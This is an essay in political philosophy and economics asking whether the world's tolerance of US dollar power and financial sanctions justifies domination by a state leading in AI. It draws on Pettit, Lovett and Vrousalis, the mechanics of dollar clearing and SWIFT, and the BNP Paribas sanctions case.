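# Dollar Power and Financial Sanctions as a Precedent for Tolerated Domination by an AI Leader

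## The argument from dollar power and three tests of domination

The US dollar is the main currency of world trade and finance. Firms, banks and governments with no other tie to the United States invoice, borrow and save in dollars. Payments between their banks ultimately settle through accounts at banks in the United States, a process called dollar clearing, and those banks have to obey US law. The US government can therefore order them to stop handling money for a foreign company, bank or ministry, which will then struggle to pay or collect dollars anywhere. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, runs these sanctions and keeps the lists of targets.

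Primary sanctions are prohibitions on US persons and on transactions with a US link. Secondary sanctions threaten foreigners with penalties, usually loss of access to the US market or financial system, for dealings that have no US link. For example, a Turkish bank may handle a euro payment from an Iranian buyer to a Turkish seller without involving any American person or account, but the United States can still threaten to cut the bank off from the US financial system.

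Most states tolerate this power. Countries outside the core of the US-led financial system rely on continued access to its hubs for trade, investment and capital flows, according to a Georgetown Security Studies Review article on Russia's adaptation to sanctions.

Debates over AI raise a similar worry about any state that pulls far ahead in AI infrastructure: the chips, data centres, cloud services and models that others need to build or use advanced AI. People usually have the United States in mind. Critics object that such a lead, here called AI primacy, would amount to domination because everyone else would need the leader's permission to run their hospitals, armies and tax offices, however well it behaved. One possible reply is that the world already tolerates this kind of domination in the form of the dollar.

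### The argument in steps

In full, the reply runs like this:

1. The United States holds a largely unchecked power over other parties' access to dollars.
2. To hold such a power over others is to dominate them.
3. Other states tolerate that domination.
4. What they tolerate is tolerable.
5. A leading state's control of AI infrastructure would be relevantly similar.
6. So domination is no decisive objection to AI primacy.

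The argument concludes only that the prospect of domination by an AI leader is not enough to settle the debate over AI primacy. Someone who accepts this can still count domination as a harm, and can still oppose AI primacy because of the danger of accidents or war.

The argument requires "domination" to mean the same thing when the defender applies it to the dollar as when the critic applies it to AI. "Tolerate" is also ambiguous, since it could describe a government that approves of an arrangement, one that bargained its way into it, or one that resents it but sees no way out. It also matters who is doing the tolerating. Philip Pettit, the Princeton philosopher whose work set off most of the current writing on domination, accepts in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that if the domination of a collective matters, it matters because of what it does to the individuals inside. A finance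 ministry's acceptance of Washington's power does not show that an importer whose bank closed its account accepts it too.

Defenders of primacy could make this argument about AI, but no author seems to have done so in print. They have published related proposals. Navin Girishankar's *Turning the AI Revolution into Dollar Dominance*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes that the US government license advanced chips only to countries that commit to settling their AI-enabled exports in dollars or dollar-backed digital tokens. The model is the petrodollar, the 1970s arrangement under which Saudi Arabia sold oil for dollars. Benjamin Jensen's *From the Petrodollar to the Tokendollar*, also from CSIS, proposes making the dollar the default unit for pricing tokens, the small pieces of data that AI models process and generate.

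Both men treat dollar power as a template for AI power, which gives some support to the claim that the two are similar. Neither is answering a charge of domination, but Girishankar comes close to conceding one when he describes the danger from China. He warns that if a European hospital's diagnostic AI ran on Chinese chips and the hospital paid for it in digital yuan, Beijing could threaten to cut off access in order to influence policy. It is hard to see why the hospital would be any less exposed to Washington under the arrangement he recommends. The difference would be which government could cut off access, and perhaps how far one trusts it.

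*Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the position that the dollar argument would protect the "beneficial US hegemony thesis". This is roughly the claim that it would be good for the United States to be the first to develop AI powerful enough to secure world domination. The essay separates this from the claim that such AI is possible. World domination is also far more power than control of a payment system. Anyone who cites the dollar as a precedent should say whether they are defending a state that can cut others off from a service or a state that nobody could resist in anything, since the precedent seems to fit the first far better.

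### A charge, a justification or a forecast

A person who offers the reply could be doing any of three things with it, and they call for different evidence.

The defender might be charging the critic with inconsistency. The critic has lived with dollar power for decades without calling it intolerable, so the critic should either explain how AI is different or drop the complaint. This charge works even if the defender thinks dollar power is unacceptable, or doesn't think it is domination at all, as long as it counts as domination by the critic's own test and the critic puts up with it. But the critic can answer the charge by condemning both dollar power and domination by an AI leader, and some will do so gladly. In *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?* (2024), Miriam Ronzoni, a political theorist at Manchester, already counts the domination of states by other states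 among the most pressing problems.

The charge also has a more damaging version. Theorists of domination worry about a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) records as "cheap domination". If a definition is so wide that nearly everyone dominates nearly everyone, domination becomes an unavoidable part of social life and there is no point in complaining about it. The defender can therefore argue that a test that counts ordinary dependence on the dollar as domination is too broad to condemn anything, including AI primacy. Whether this argument works depends entirely on which test the critic uses.

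The defender might instead mean the reply as a moral justification, arguing that dollar power is acceptable and AI primacy would be like it, so AI primacy would be acceptable too. This argument needs every premise, and it depends most on the step from "states tolerate it" to "it is tolerable". That step infers a moral judgment from a fact about behaviour, but people tolerate many wrongs. The defender needs a further reason, perhaps consent, shared benefit, or the lack of a better alternative. The hegemon's good intentions would not be enough for Pettit, who rejects even a benevolent hegemon.

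The argument also depends on how domination is defined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists mostly agree that domination is an unjust form of power. If domination is unjust by definition, a defender who grants that the dollar dominates has also granted that it is unjust, and must argue that some injustices are tolerable, which is possible but difficult. The defender does better with a descriptive definition that leaves the moral question open: someone is dominated when another party has a power to interfere in their choices that they cannot effectively check, whether or not that party uses it. The critic has no reason to reject this definition, since it does not favour the defender and lets both sides examine the facts before they debate the moral question.

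Finally, the reply may only be a forecast that states will adjust to an AI leader as they adjusted to the dollar. This forecast does not depend on the claims about domination and tolerability. It requires only that the two cases be similar in what drives governments' behaviour, above all how much they would lose by leaving. Some current advice to middle powers fits the forecast. Chatham House, the London institute, recommends "informed dependence" to countries that align with an AI superpower, which means putting the terms in writing, knowing what they are giving up, watching the risks and keeping options open. It acknowledges that junior partners have little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities shift, and that they may have to adopt its standards and values against their own preferences.

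But adapting can include reducing dependence on the dominant power. AMRO, the research office that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, notes that these countries have been trying to settle trade in local currencies, link their payment systems and pool reserves against dollar shortages. It urges them to cover energy, AI and payments in one strategy for limiting dependence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* grants that no middle power can match the United States or China across all of AI technology, and proposes the more modest aim of keeping dependence from turning into subordination. If states adapt to AI primacy by building ways around it, the forecast will be correct but of little help to defenders of primacy. Even if states do submit, that doesn't answer the objection that they would be wronged.

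### Pettit: a power to interfere at will

All three readings depend on whether dollar power is domination, or at least on what about it resembles domination. The modern debate comes out of the republican revival, which Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner led from the 1990s. They opposed the liberal idea, which Isaiah Berlin made famous, that a person is free so long as nobody interferes. Republicans reply that a Roman slave whose master happens to be kind is still not free, even if nobody interferes with the slave for years.

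Pettit's most recent statement of the idea is in *Domination and Subordination*. To interfere with someone's choice is to remove one of the options, replace it with a worse one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. To dominate the choice is to have the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. The everyday example is an employee whose boss could fire them for speaking out for or against the government. At election time the boss lets everyone talk as they please, but Pettit denies that the employee is free in the sense that counts, because they speak only with the boss's permission.

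Older writers said that the boss has arbitrary power. Pettit explains that "arbitrary" describes the power, not its use, and means unchecked. The distinction matters for sanctions because many people who approve of a particular sanction hear "arbitrary" as an accusation and dismiss the argument. In Pettit's sense, the United States could sanction only the guilty, for excellent reasons, and its power would still be arbitrary if nobody outside could stop it from doing otherwise. By the same reasoning, promises of restraint do little to reduce domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit holds that domination is reduced only by external checks or by inner barriers so deep that they disable the powerful party.

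Pettit applies this to states as well as to people. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* aims for a world in which no people, acting through its state, is dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation. An earlier article, *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), has the most useful vocabulary for describing dollar power. It calls the evil alien control, meaning control over an agent's choices that the agent does not itself control, and distinguishes three forms. One state may interfere with another. It may practise what Pettit calls invigilation, leaving the other state alone but standing ready to interfere if that state makes a choice it opposes. Or it may intimidate, so that the weaker state restricts its own choices because it believes the stronger one is ready to act. Pettit lists freezing another state's bank holdings among the means of doing these things,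 so dollar power falls within the ordinary scope of the theory.

Washington uses dollar power to interfere when it blocks a payment. It invigilates when it is ready to sanction a government for signing a contract that Washington opposes, and it intimidates when the government never negotiates that contract for fear of sanctions. Only the blocked payment leaves a public record. On this view, the number of sanctions is therefore a poor measure of domination, since OFAC might add few names to its lists in a year because everyone complied with Washington's wishes.

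One objection is that the test is too easy to meet. A gentle giant could beat up most of his neighbours but would never consider it, and it seems silly to say that he dominates the street. Republicans have a reasonable answer, which is to read "could" more strictly. It covers only what someone can do without penalties from the law or from other people, so a giant who would go to prison for assault lacks the relevant power. Pettit also allows that nobody needs protection against trivial penalties. His standard is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. For the dollar, the test therefore depends on what consequences the US government would face for blocking a payment and who could make it stop, rather than on whether it could physically block one.

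### Lovett: three conditions together

Frank Lovett, a political theorist who has often written with Pettit, offers a more demanding test. In *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?* (2016), he writes that people or groups experience domination to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power over them. He developed this account at length in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010). The test has three conditions, all of which must hold: dependency, an imbalance of power, and arbitrariness.

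Lovett's example is a marriage in a patriarchal society. Custom and law close off most ways for a woman to live outside marriage, so she depends on the relationship. Her husband can change what she does, but she cannot do the same to him, and the law largely lets him decide how to treat her. Good job prospects and easy divorce would reduce her dependency even if he stayed as domineering as ever. A court that reliably protected her would make his power less arbitrary even if she were no better able to leave. Domination in Lovett's sense comes in degrees, and it can be reduced by lessening the dependency, the imbalance of power or the arbitrariness.

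Constanza Guajardo applies this framework to money. *The ethics of the international monetary system* (2026) concerns exchange rates and capital flows, not sanctions, but its treatment of the conditions for domination is relevant to both. Guajardo reasonably assumes an imbalance of power between states and concentrates on dependency and arbitrariness.

A party's dependency is measured by its exit cost, meaning what it would lose by leaving the relationship for its best available alternative. Lovett assumes that hardly anyone wants to be controlled by others, so people who stay in such a relationship probably do so because they are dependent. This assumption is a problem for defenders of AI primacy. The argument from dollar power treats states' continued use of the dollar system as a sign that the system is tolerable, but on Lovett's account it may be a symptom of domination. Lovett draws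 a parallel with people who take sweatshop jobs, or work without papers in rich countries, to feed their families. They may be choosing sensibly, but they still place themselves under a boss's arbitrary power.

Guajardo distinguishes two kinds of arbitrariness. A power is procedurally arbitrary when no effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned constrain it from outside. Institutions are substantively arbitrary when they fail to consider the welfare, outlook and interests of those they affect. Guajardo gives taxes as an example of interference that is not arbitrary, because citizens control the law that sets them. If a rich lobby captures the legislature, the law becomes an arbitrary interference for everyone else. In the case of sanctions, OFAC acts under statutes, publishes regulations and answers to courts, so a defender can fairly say that its power is far less arbitrary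 than a slaveholder's. But American citizens control those statutes, and a bank in Dubai has no vote. The legal form of OFAC's power does not by itself show that the bank has any control over it.

Guajardo likes the test's strictness for international use because interference is everywhere in an interdependent world, and a looser test would condemn all of it. Lovett's conditions are therefore a fairly good answer to the worry that domination is too easy to find. If dollar power meets all three, nobody can say that the critic found domination only by defining it loosely.

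### Domination by position

A worker with no property or savings has to find an employer. No particular employer has power over this worker yet, and the worker can turn down any one of them, but not all of them. Nineteenth-century labour radicals saw this as a kind of servitude. The examples of Pettit's employee and Lovett's wife don't quite capture it, because each has an identifiable master.

Structural domination, in the sense relevant to the dollar, arises from a party's position in a system of rules and dependencies, and not only from one agent's decisions. Cécile Laborde and Ronzoni apply this idea to relations between states. In a passage that Lovett quotes, they argue that supranational institutions "often act as channels that amplify, rather than bind, interstate power". Powerful countries shaped the institutions to suit themselves, while weak ones have little choice but to join,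 get little say as members, and find their domestic options narrowed. Ronzoni's later article adds the case of multinational firms that can threaten to relocate. Ronzoni observes that a firm often does not need to make the threat, because the possibility of relocation is enough. A government that fears losing a factory may keep labour standards low before anyone asks it to.

Nicholas Vrousalis gives the most precise account of what makes domination structural. *The Capitalist Cage* (2020) contrasts two stories about a pit. In the first, a man finds a woman who has fallen in and demands an extortionate price to pull her out. He would have done the same to another man, and a man could as easily have fallen in. If this is domination, it is merely interpersonal. In the second, someone pushes only women into pits, which enables the man to demand his price. Vrousalis calls the pusher a regulator,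 and defines structural domination as a three-place relation between a dominator, a dominated party, and the regulators (people, roles or norms) who uphold the relation between them.

For Vrousalis, a regulator's conduct must at least express the relation of domination and uphold it, so merely helping to cause the relation to continue is not enough. In the case of the dollar, the US government would be the dominator, a foreign trading firm the dominated party, and the firm's local bank one of the regulators. The bank needs a correspondent account, which is an account at another bank that lets it pay in a currency it cannot reach directly. If the bank turns the firm away because an American correspondent might object, it upholds Washington's power without having received any order, but it does not do so if it turns the firm away as a bad credit risk. Vrousalis also holds that structural domination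 reaches people who stay out of the relationship, as patriarchy reaches the unmarried woman. A firm that gives up dollars may therefore still be dominated if giving them up leaves it with a worse set of choices.

Structural theorists disagree about whether structures themselves dominate. Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan think they do. Vrousalis thinks this confuses the conditions that make domination possible with the party that dominates. Pettit insists that only agents dominate, but he accepts that people suffer "structural domination" when they live under structures that help agents to dominate them. The dispute matters less for the dollar because there is an agent at the hub of the system, the US government. The position test is useful because it draws attention to what that agent does not have to do.

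### Where the tests part company

The three tests give the same result in most clear cases of domination, but Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2019) examines a case in which they differ. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South robs an elderly slaveholder, and could beat him to death if he refused to pay. For those few minutes the robber has an uncontrolled power to interfere, so on the bare capacity test he dominates his victim. On Lovett's conditions it seems that he does not, since the slaveholder does not depend on any continuing relationship with him. On the test of position, the robber is the one who is dominated, because law and custom still mark him as property. Gädeke calls the robber's power in the encounter an "opportunistic capacity to interfere".

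Like a mugger, a small country that seizes an American-owned mine may briefly hold unchecked power over the owners, but nobody would conclude that it dominates the United States. A single episode is not enough to establish domination, and this also applies when the United States is the one interfering. Freezing one account shows that Washington can interfere with the holder, but it takes more than that to show that Washington dominates the holder.

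The tests give different results under two hypothetical changes to the dollar system that are closer to the question about AI. Suppose a shipping company earns in several currencies and could drop the dollar next month at a small loss, while Washington keeps an unchecked power to blacklist it. The company depends little on the dollar, so by Lovett's test there is little domination. Pettit's test gives the same result only if the loss is so trivial that the company has no reason to defer. Suppose instead that Congress gave every foreign bank a full hearing by independent judges before any penalty, and that the judges often ruled against the government. The power would be much less arbitrary, and both Pettit and Lovett would have to count that as a real gain. But the bank would still have nowhere else to clear its dollars, and its compliance staff might still refuse the same customers because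 they feared the cost of a hearing. A theorist who defines domination by position would therefore see less change. A defender of AI primacy who promises good legal safeguards is in effect offering this second reform.

The three tests need evidence from different parts of the dollar's record. Pettit's test requires evidence on who can stop a payment, which depends on how dollar clearing works, and on who can overrule them, which depends on courts, licences and Congress. Lovett's test requires the same evidence on checks, plus a measure of exit cost. The best natural experiment for exit cost is what European companies did when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018 and their own governments told them to carry on trading. The sanctions on Russia since 2022 also bear on arbitrariness, because Washington acted with allies who had a say. The test of domination by position requires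 evidence on the layout of the correspondent banking network and on how banks behaved when no official had contacted them. The clearing system and the Iran episode both supply some of this evidence.

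## How a dollar payment gives Washington control

By Pettit's test, Washington dominates a foreign firm if it can interfere in the firm's payments more or less at will. To see where it can interfere with a payment, suppose an importer in Istanbul owes a machine-tool maker in Pune, India, 10 million dollars. Neither company is American, and the goods never pass through the United States. The two firms agreed on dollars because the supplier buys its steel in dollars and the importer can borrow them. This is common. The political scientist Daniel McDowell, in *Payments Power*, puts the US share of world trade at only about 10 percent, but the share of trade settled in dollars at roughly half.

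### Ten million dollars from Istanbul to Pune

The importer tells its Turkish bank to pay, and the bank takes 10 million dollars off the importer's balance. This step happens entirely within Turkey. The importer's dollars were only a promise by the Turkish bank, and the supplier's bank in India has no reason to accept that promise. The Indian bank will accept the dollars that the Turkish bank keeps in a correspondent account at a bank in New York, so the Turkish bank has to pay with those.

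It therefore sends an instruction over SWIFT, a Belgium-based cooperative that carries such messages between banks but does not move money. The instruction names the payer, the payee, the amount and the banks along the way.

If the Indian bank has an account at the same New York bank, the New York bank simply subtracts 10 million dollars from one account and adds it to the other. McDowell describes a payment of this kind from an Argentine company to a firm in Kansas, with J.P. Morgan Chase as the intermediary between two banks that hold no accounts with each other.

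If the two foreign banks use different New York banks, the first New York bank must pay the second through either Fedwire or CHIPS. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs Fedwire, which moves the full sum at once between the two banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve. CHIPS, the Clearing House Interbank Payments System, is a private network that offsets its members' payments against one another, so they need much less cash to settle a day's payments. It also settles through an account at the Federal Reserve. The second New York bank then credits the Indian bank, which credits the supplier.

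McDowell counts around 50 banks as members of CHIPS. Some are foreign, but every member must have a presence in the United States and obey US law. McDowell reports that 96 percent of cross-border dollar payments involved a CHIPS member. That figure comes from a 2006 Treasury document, so the exact share has probably changed.

US law applies once the first New York bank handles the payment instruction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* in its case against the French bank BNP Paribas gives the legal basis. US rules on Sudan prohibited the export of American services to that country without a licence, and moving dollars for a customer is a service. A New York bank that passes on a Sudanese company's payment is therefore exporting a service to Sudan, wherever the goods are and whoever is buying them.

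Suppose the Indian supplier is on OFAC's list. The New York bank's software matches the name, and the bank must freeze the $10 million and report it to OFAC. It may not send the money back. The importer has paid, the supplier has received nothing, and anyone who wants the money released has to apply to OFAC in Washington.

Some dollar payments don't pass through the United States. If the supplier had an account at the importer's own Turkish bank, the bank could move the balance from one customer to the other. But the supplier would then hold a claim on a Turkish bank, and would have to go through New York as soon as it wanted to pay its steel mill. McDowell also lists four offshore centres, in Hong Kong, Manila, Singapore and Tokyo, where banks can settle dollar transfers outside US jurisdiction, though they handle a small share of the total. Hong Kong's system settles on the books of HSBC,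 a commercial bank that could hardly do without its own American accounts, so the system is still exposed to US pressure.

### Messages and money

SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, is separate from the payment system itself, and different governments control the two. News reports often confuse them. SWIFT is a Belgian company bound by Belgian and EU law, and the National Bank of Belgium leads its oversight. The European Union ordered it to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012 and Russian banks from 2022. In 2018, however, the threat of US sanctions was enough to make SWIFT drop Iranian banks while the EU resisted. Washington can put pressure on SWIFT, but it cannot give it instructions as it can a bank in New York.

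The two levers also do different damage. A bank that loses SWIFT keeps its accounts and can still send payment instructions, but by a slower and clumsier route in every currency, including euros and yen. A bank that loses its New York accounts can still send messages and pay in euros, but it has no dollars in New York for anyone to move.

SWIFT and dollar clearing differ in who has to agree, which is the important difference for domination. The United States can use SWIFT against someone much more easily with Europe's cooperation, and Europe's opposition is at least an obstacle. Dollar clearing requires no other government's consent, so any outside check on the power to stop the payment to Pune would have to come from something other than another country's control of the clearing system.

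### Four tools, in order of reach

The basic tool is blocking. OFAC puts a person, company or government body on its list of Specially Designated Nationals. Anyone subject to US law must then freeze any of the target's property in their possession and may not deal with the target. Banks, rather than OFAC, stop nearly all the payments, using software that screens each message for listed names, embargoed countries and other telltale words or numbers. McDowell explains that the penalties are deliberately severe to give banks a reason to police themselves and report what they find.

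The second tool blocks companies that are not on the list. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company counts as blocked if listed persons own at least half of it, directly or through other companies. Since 2014 OFAC has added together the stakes of different listed persons. If one listed investor owns 30 percent of the supplier in Pune and another owns 20 percent, the supplier is blocked, even though a bank searching the list would not find its name. The rule covers ownership, not control, so a listed chairman with a tenth of the shares would not trigger it.

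Screening therefore takes research and judgment. The New York bank has to know who owns a company in Pune, perhaps through a holding company in Cyprus, and it bears the risk of being wrong. If it refuses the payment, it loses only a small fee. Banks probably refuse many payments that the law allows, without OFAC or anyone else ordering them to.

The third tool restricts foreign banks' access to accounts at American banks. Section 311 of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury forbid American banks to keep correspondent accounts for a foreign bank. OFAC also maintains a list of foreign banks whose American accounts are closed or restricted. In 2017 the Treasury used Section 311 against the Bank of Dandong, a Chinese bank that it believed was laundering money for North Korea. McDowell compares this with the Treasury's 2005 action against Banco Delta Asia in Macau. The ban affects every customer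 of the bank. If the Turkish bank lost its New York accounts because of another client, the importer could no longer make dollar payments through it, even though nobody had accused the importer of anything.

Secondary sanctions go furthest because they apply even to payments that never pass through New York. If the importer and its listed supplier settled in euros instead, the Turkish bank would be risking its entire dollar business for the fee on one transfer, since Washington could close the bank's correspondent accounts or put the bank itself on the list. McDowell seems right that secondary sanctions take away much of what the target could have used to replace the dollars it lost to primary sanctions.

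This tool attaches a penalty to a euro payment between Turkey and India, and Pettit counts attaching a penalty to an option as interference. That holds even though, as a defender can fairly say, the legal form is only a decision by the United States about who may have an account on its own soil, which any country may make.

### What BNP Paribas did

BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France, pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 9 July 2014 to conspiring to break US sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba (U.S. Department of Justice, *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court*, 2014). The statement of facts it accepted is the best public account of how a foreign bank got around New York's filters and what happened when it was caught.

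Most of the money was Sudanese. In 1997, shortly after the United States imposed its embargo on Sudan, the bank's Geneva subsidiary became the only European correspondent of a Sudanese government bank, which told the country's other main banks to use Geneva too. By 2006 letters of credit that Geneva managed covered about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. (In a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the seller once it has the shipping documents.)

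The payments had to pass through the United States, so staff left out names that would set off the filters there. Until 2004 the bank's written policy was not to mention Sudanese entities in messages to American banks. The Geneva office also used what it called satellite banks, which were outside both Sudan and the United States. A Sudanese bank would transfer dollars to a satellite bank's account inside BNP Paribas Geneva, where no American could see the transfer. A day or two later, the satellite bank would send the same amount through New York in its own name. The delay made the two transfers harder to connect. When American filters blocked Cuban payments, staff sometimes removed every mention of Cuba and resent them through another bank.

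The only link to the US was that the money passed through New York. At first much of it went through BNP Paribas's own New York branch. In 2004, after American regulators criticised that branch's controls, executives moved the sanctioned business to an unaffiliated American bank. A law firm had advised that US authorities might be unable to punish BNP Paribas if none of its own American operations took part. The same opinion acknowledged that US sanctions would still apply to the payments and that the American bank would have to freeze them, so the arrangement worked only while that bank did not know what it was handling.

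By mid-2006 the lawyers had changed their advice. US law makes it a crime to cause a violation as well as to commit one, so a bank in Geneva can break the law through payments processed on another firm's computers in New York. In July 2006 BNP Paribas issued a policy for all its branches and subsidiaries, saying that banks outside the United States had to take American sanctions into account in any dollar transaction. The bank still continued its dollar business with Sudan for almost another year. In May 2007 OFAC officials met executives of the New York branch, expressed concern and asked for an internal investigation. The bank decided to stop the business the next month.

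In this case, Washington failed for years to stop thousands of payments by parties it had expressly banned, because its control depends on what is written in the payment message. But once officials knew about the payments, a meeting and a request were enough to end a business that had continued despite repeated warnings from the bank's own compliance staff.

The Iranian part of the case also helps show how much discretion Washington has. In November 2008 OFAC revoked the U-turn exemption, which had let American banks clear dollar payments connected with Iran if the money went from one foreign bank outside Iran to another. A payment that would have been lawful in October could therefore be a crime in December.

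### How the penalty was built

BNP Paribas's penalties totaled 8.9736 billion dollars, made up of a forfeiture of 8.8336 billion and a fine of 140 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*. The forfeiture equals the face value of the payments that prosecutors counted: about 6.4 billion dollars for Sudan, 1.747 billion for Cuba and 687 million for Iran. The bank therefore had to give up the full amount of these payments, most of which belonged to its customers, not just the fees it had earned.

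Prosecutors counted only some of the payments, apparently those BNP Paribas processed after it could no longer plead ignorance. The Sudanese total starts in July 2006, when the bank acknowledged in its own policy that US sanctions applied, though the payments went back to 2002. Most of the Iranian total comes from payments made from December 2011 on, when a British bank blocked a payment by a Dubai company and told BNP Paribas that the company had ties to Iran.

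Several agencies shared the money. BNP Paribas paid 2.2434 billion dollars to New York State's financial regulator and 508 million to the Federal Reserve, and it could credit both payments against the forfeiture. OFAC's penalty of 963 million dollars counted as paid once the bank had paid the Justice Department.

The state regulator also barred the business lines at the centre of the case from clearing dollars through the New York branch and other affiliates for a year. BNP Paribas said publicly that those businesses would clear through another bank during 2015, as part of the group already did, and that it expected no material effect on clients. The authorities therefore took a great deal of money from the bank but left its access to dollars intact. A foreign bank in New York answers to more than one American authority, and this ban came from the state rather than from Washington.

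There is only thin evidence of what other banks learned. Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, said that this was his office's seventh large sanctions case against an international bank since 2009. He put the total forfeitures at about 12 billion dollars and said that the cases had led to "a fundamental change in the way all banks conduct their business". Vance was describing his own success and offered no measurements. But the statement of facts provides two small pieces of independent support, both involving banks that seem to have turned away business without needing a call from an official. The British bank that blocked the Dubai company's payment in 2011 also refused to do any more business with it. In January 2012 the American branch of a German bank rejected another of the company's payments after the bank's own research indicated that the company was "controlled from Iran".

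These banks look like what Vrousalis calls regulators, parties that uphold a relation of domination between two others. Two examples are limited evidence, though, and US law already bound the German bank's branch. No court tested the prosecutors' theory against a bank that contested it, because BNP Paribas pleaded guilty. But a plea that cost nine billion dollars probably persuades a compliance officer in Istanbul as much as a judgment would.

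### Chokepoints and panopticons

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman offer a general theory of this kind of power. Businesses build networks to save money. New members gain most by joining where others already are, so connections concentrate at a few hubs, and eventually no member can leave on its own without serious loss. This can happen without anyone planning it. A government with authority over a hub can then use it in two ways. It can deny others the use of the network, which is called the chokepoint effect, and it can observe what passes through, which is called the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

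SWIFT became a hub that the US government could use, even though banks founded it to avoid depending on one American bank. In the early 1970s the bank now called Citibank was developing its own messaging system, and its competitors in Europe and America worried about becoming dependent on it. A group of them founded SWIFT in 1973 and put its headquarters near Brussels to keep out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries were using it. Twenty years later the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to admit a wider range of members, after which still more institutions came to rely on it.

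Farrell and Newman add that a government needs domestic laws and agencies that can use its legal authority over the hub. They compare finance with the internet, where by one estimate 70 percent of web traffic passed through northern Virginia. The United States could watch much of that traffic, but American law and a long-standing commitment to an open internet left officials with few ways to shut other countries out. With SWIFT, they argue, the United States could both monitor payments and shut countries out, so long as it and its allies agreed.

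American access to SWIFT's data is their main example of the panopticon. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company and saying that investigators should go to the banks concerned. It kept refusing through much of the 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could issue subpoenas (legally binding demands for records). SWIFT could not easily resist because it kept a complete copy of its data at a centre in Virginia. For several years it secretly supplied records to the Treasury's Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, until the *New York Times* revealed the arrangement in 2006.

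European politicians protested on privacy grounds, but Washington sent its most senior officials to defend the programme, and it survived. An agreement between the EU and the United States has governed the transfers since 2010. Farrell and Newman think that Europe's dominant politicians quietly approved as long as they shared in the results.

Watching someone's payments is not interference as Pettit defines it, because it removes no option and attaches no penalty. But it does make threats more credible, since a government cannot punish a bank for euro payments it never hears about. McDowell writes that SWIFT's records let the Treasury see when a listed party is paid in currencies beyond American control. That probably overstates what officials are allowed to do, since the agreement with the EU limits searches to terrorism and its financing. Officials do not need SWIFT to trace dollar payments,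 because American banks must keep records of transfers of 3,000 dollars or more and produce them on request.

Farrell and Newman argue that the important global networks have become more centralised over time. This contradicts the well-established view of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the leading theorists of interdependence, that such networks have several hubs and that lopsided dependence tends to even out as others fill the gaps. Farrell and Newman's evidence is suggestive. They call their two case studies a plausibility probe and mention dollar clearing only in passing. But clearing seems to fit their theory better than SWIFT does, because the hub is on American territory and Washington needs no ally's consent to use it. Clearing also gives the United States power that the size of its market alone would not. The importer and the supplier in the example sell nothing there, so they could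 ignore Washington if it could close only its own market.

### What the dollar's shares measure

People who argue about dollar power usually cite a percentage, and it matters a great deal which one they choose. The highest comes from currency trading. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, surveys the market every three years. Its *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025) found that the dollar was on one side of 89.2 percent of all trades. Every trade involves two currencies, so the shares add up to 200 percent, and 89.2 percent therefore does not mean that nine-tenths of the money traded was dollars.

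The dollar is the currency through which people exchange other currencies. The ten most traded currency pairs all include it. A bank that wants to turn Turkish lira into Indian rupees will normally sell the lira for dollars and then use the dollars to buy rupees. Even if the importer and the supplier had agreed on rupees, the transaction might still have involved a dollar payment between banks. Sales desks in Britain handle about 38 percent of currency trading and those in the United States only 19 percent, but this matters little to Washington because the dollar side of a London trade still has to settle.

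The figure is a poor guide to how much ordinary commerce depends on the dollar. Companies outside finance accounted for 5 percent of turnover, though the BIS notes that some of them trade through financial subsidiaries. Most of the rest came from banks and investment funds trading with one another, often to borrow dollars for a few days or to insure against changes in exchange rates.

The dollar's share of payments is lower. RIA Novosti's *Доля евро в расчетах через SWIFT достигла исторического минимума* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency on SWIFT's figures, gives 51.3 percent for October 2026, up 1.67 points from September. Voronoi's *Charted* (2026) gives 52.09 percent for August, so the share must have dropped by more than two points in September before rising again. A single month's change is therefore not enough to show a trend. Longer comparisons are risky too. McDowell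 reports 40 to 45 percent for 2014 to 2018, but SWIFT changed how it collects the data in 2023, according to The Standard's *US Dollar retains global finance backbone with half share in December SWIFT*, so part of the apparent rise may come from the new method.

These figures include payments within the eurozone, such as one from Munich to Milan, which would be in euros whatever Washington did. Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026) also calculates shares without these payments, which raises the dollar's share for May 2026 from 50.73 to 59.10 percent. The second figure is better for judging leverage over international business.

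It still covers only messages that banks send over SWIFT, and SWIFT warns that banks have other ways to communicate. *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding, 2026) reports an estimate by Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank. He puts the yuan's share of global payments at 6 to 7 percent when China's own cross-border system and transfers inside banks are included, compared with 3 to 4 percent in SWIFT's data. Pan has an interest in a high figure, but an upward correction is believable because SWIFT's statistics leave out payments that avoid its network. All of these shares are also measured by value. A few enormous transfers between banks can outweigh the payments of thousands of importers, so a currency that accounts for half the money could be used by much more or much less than half of the firms.

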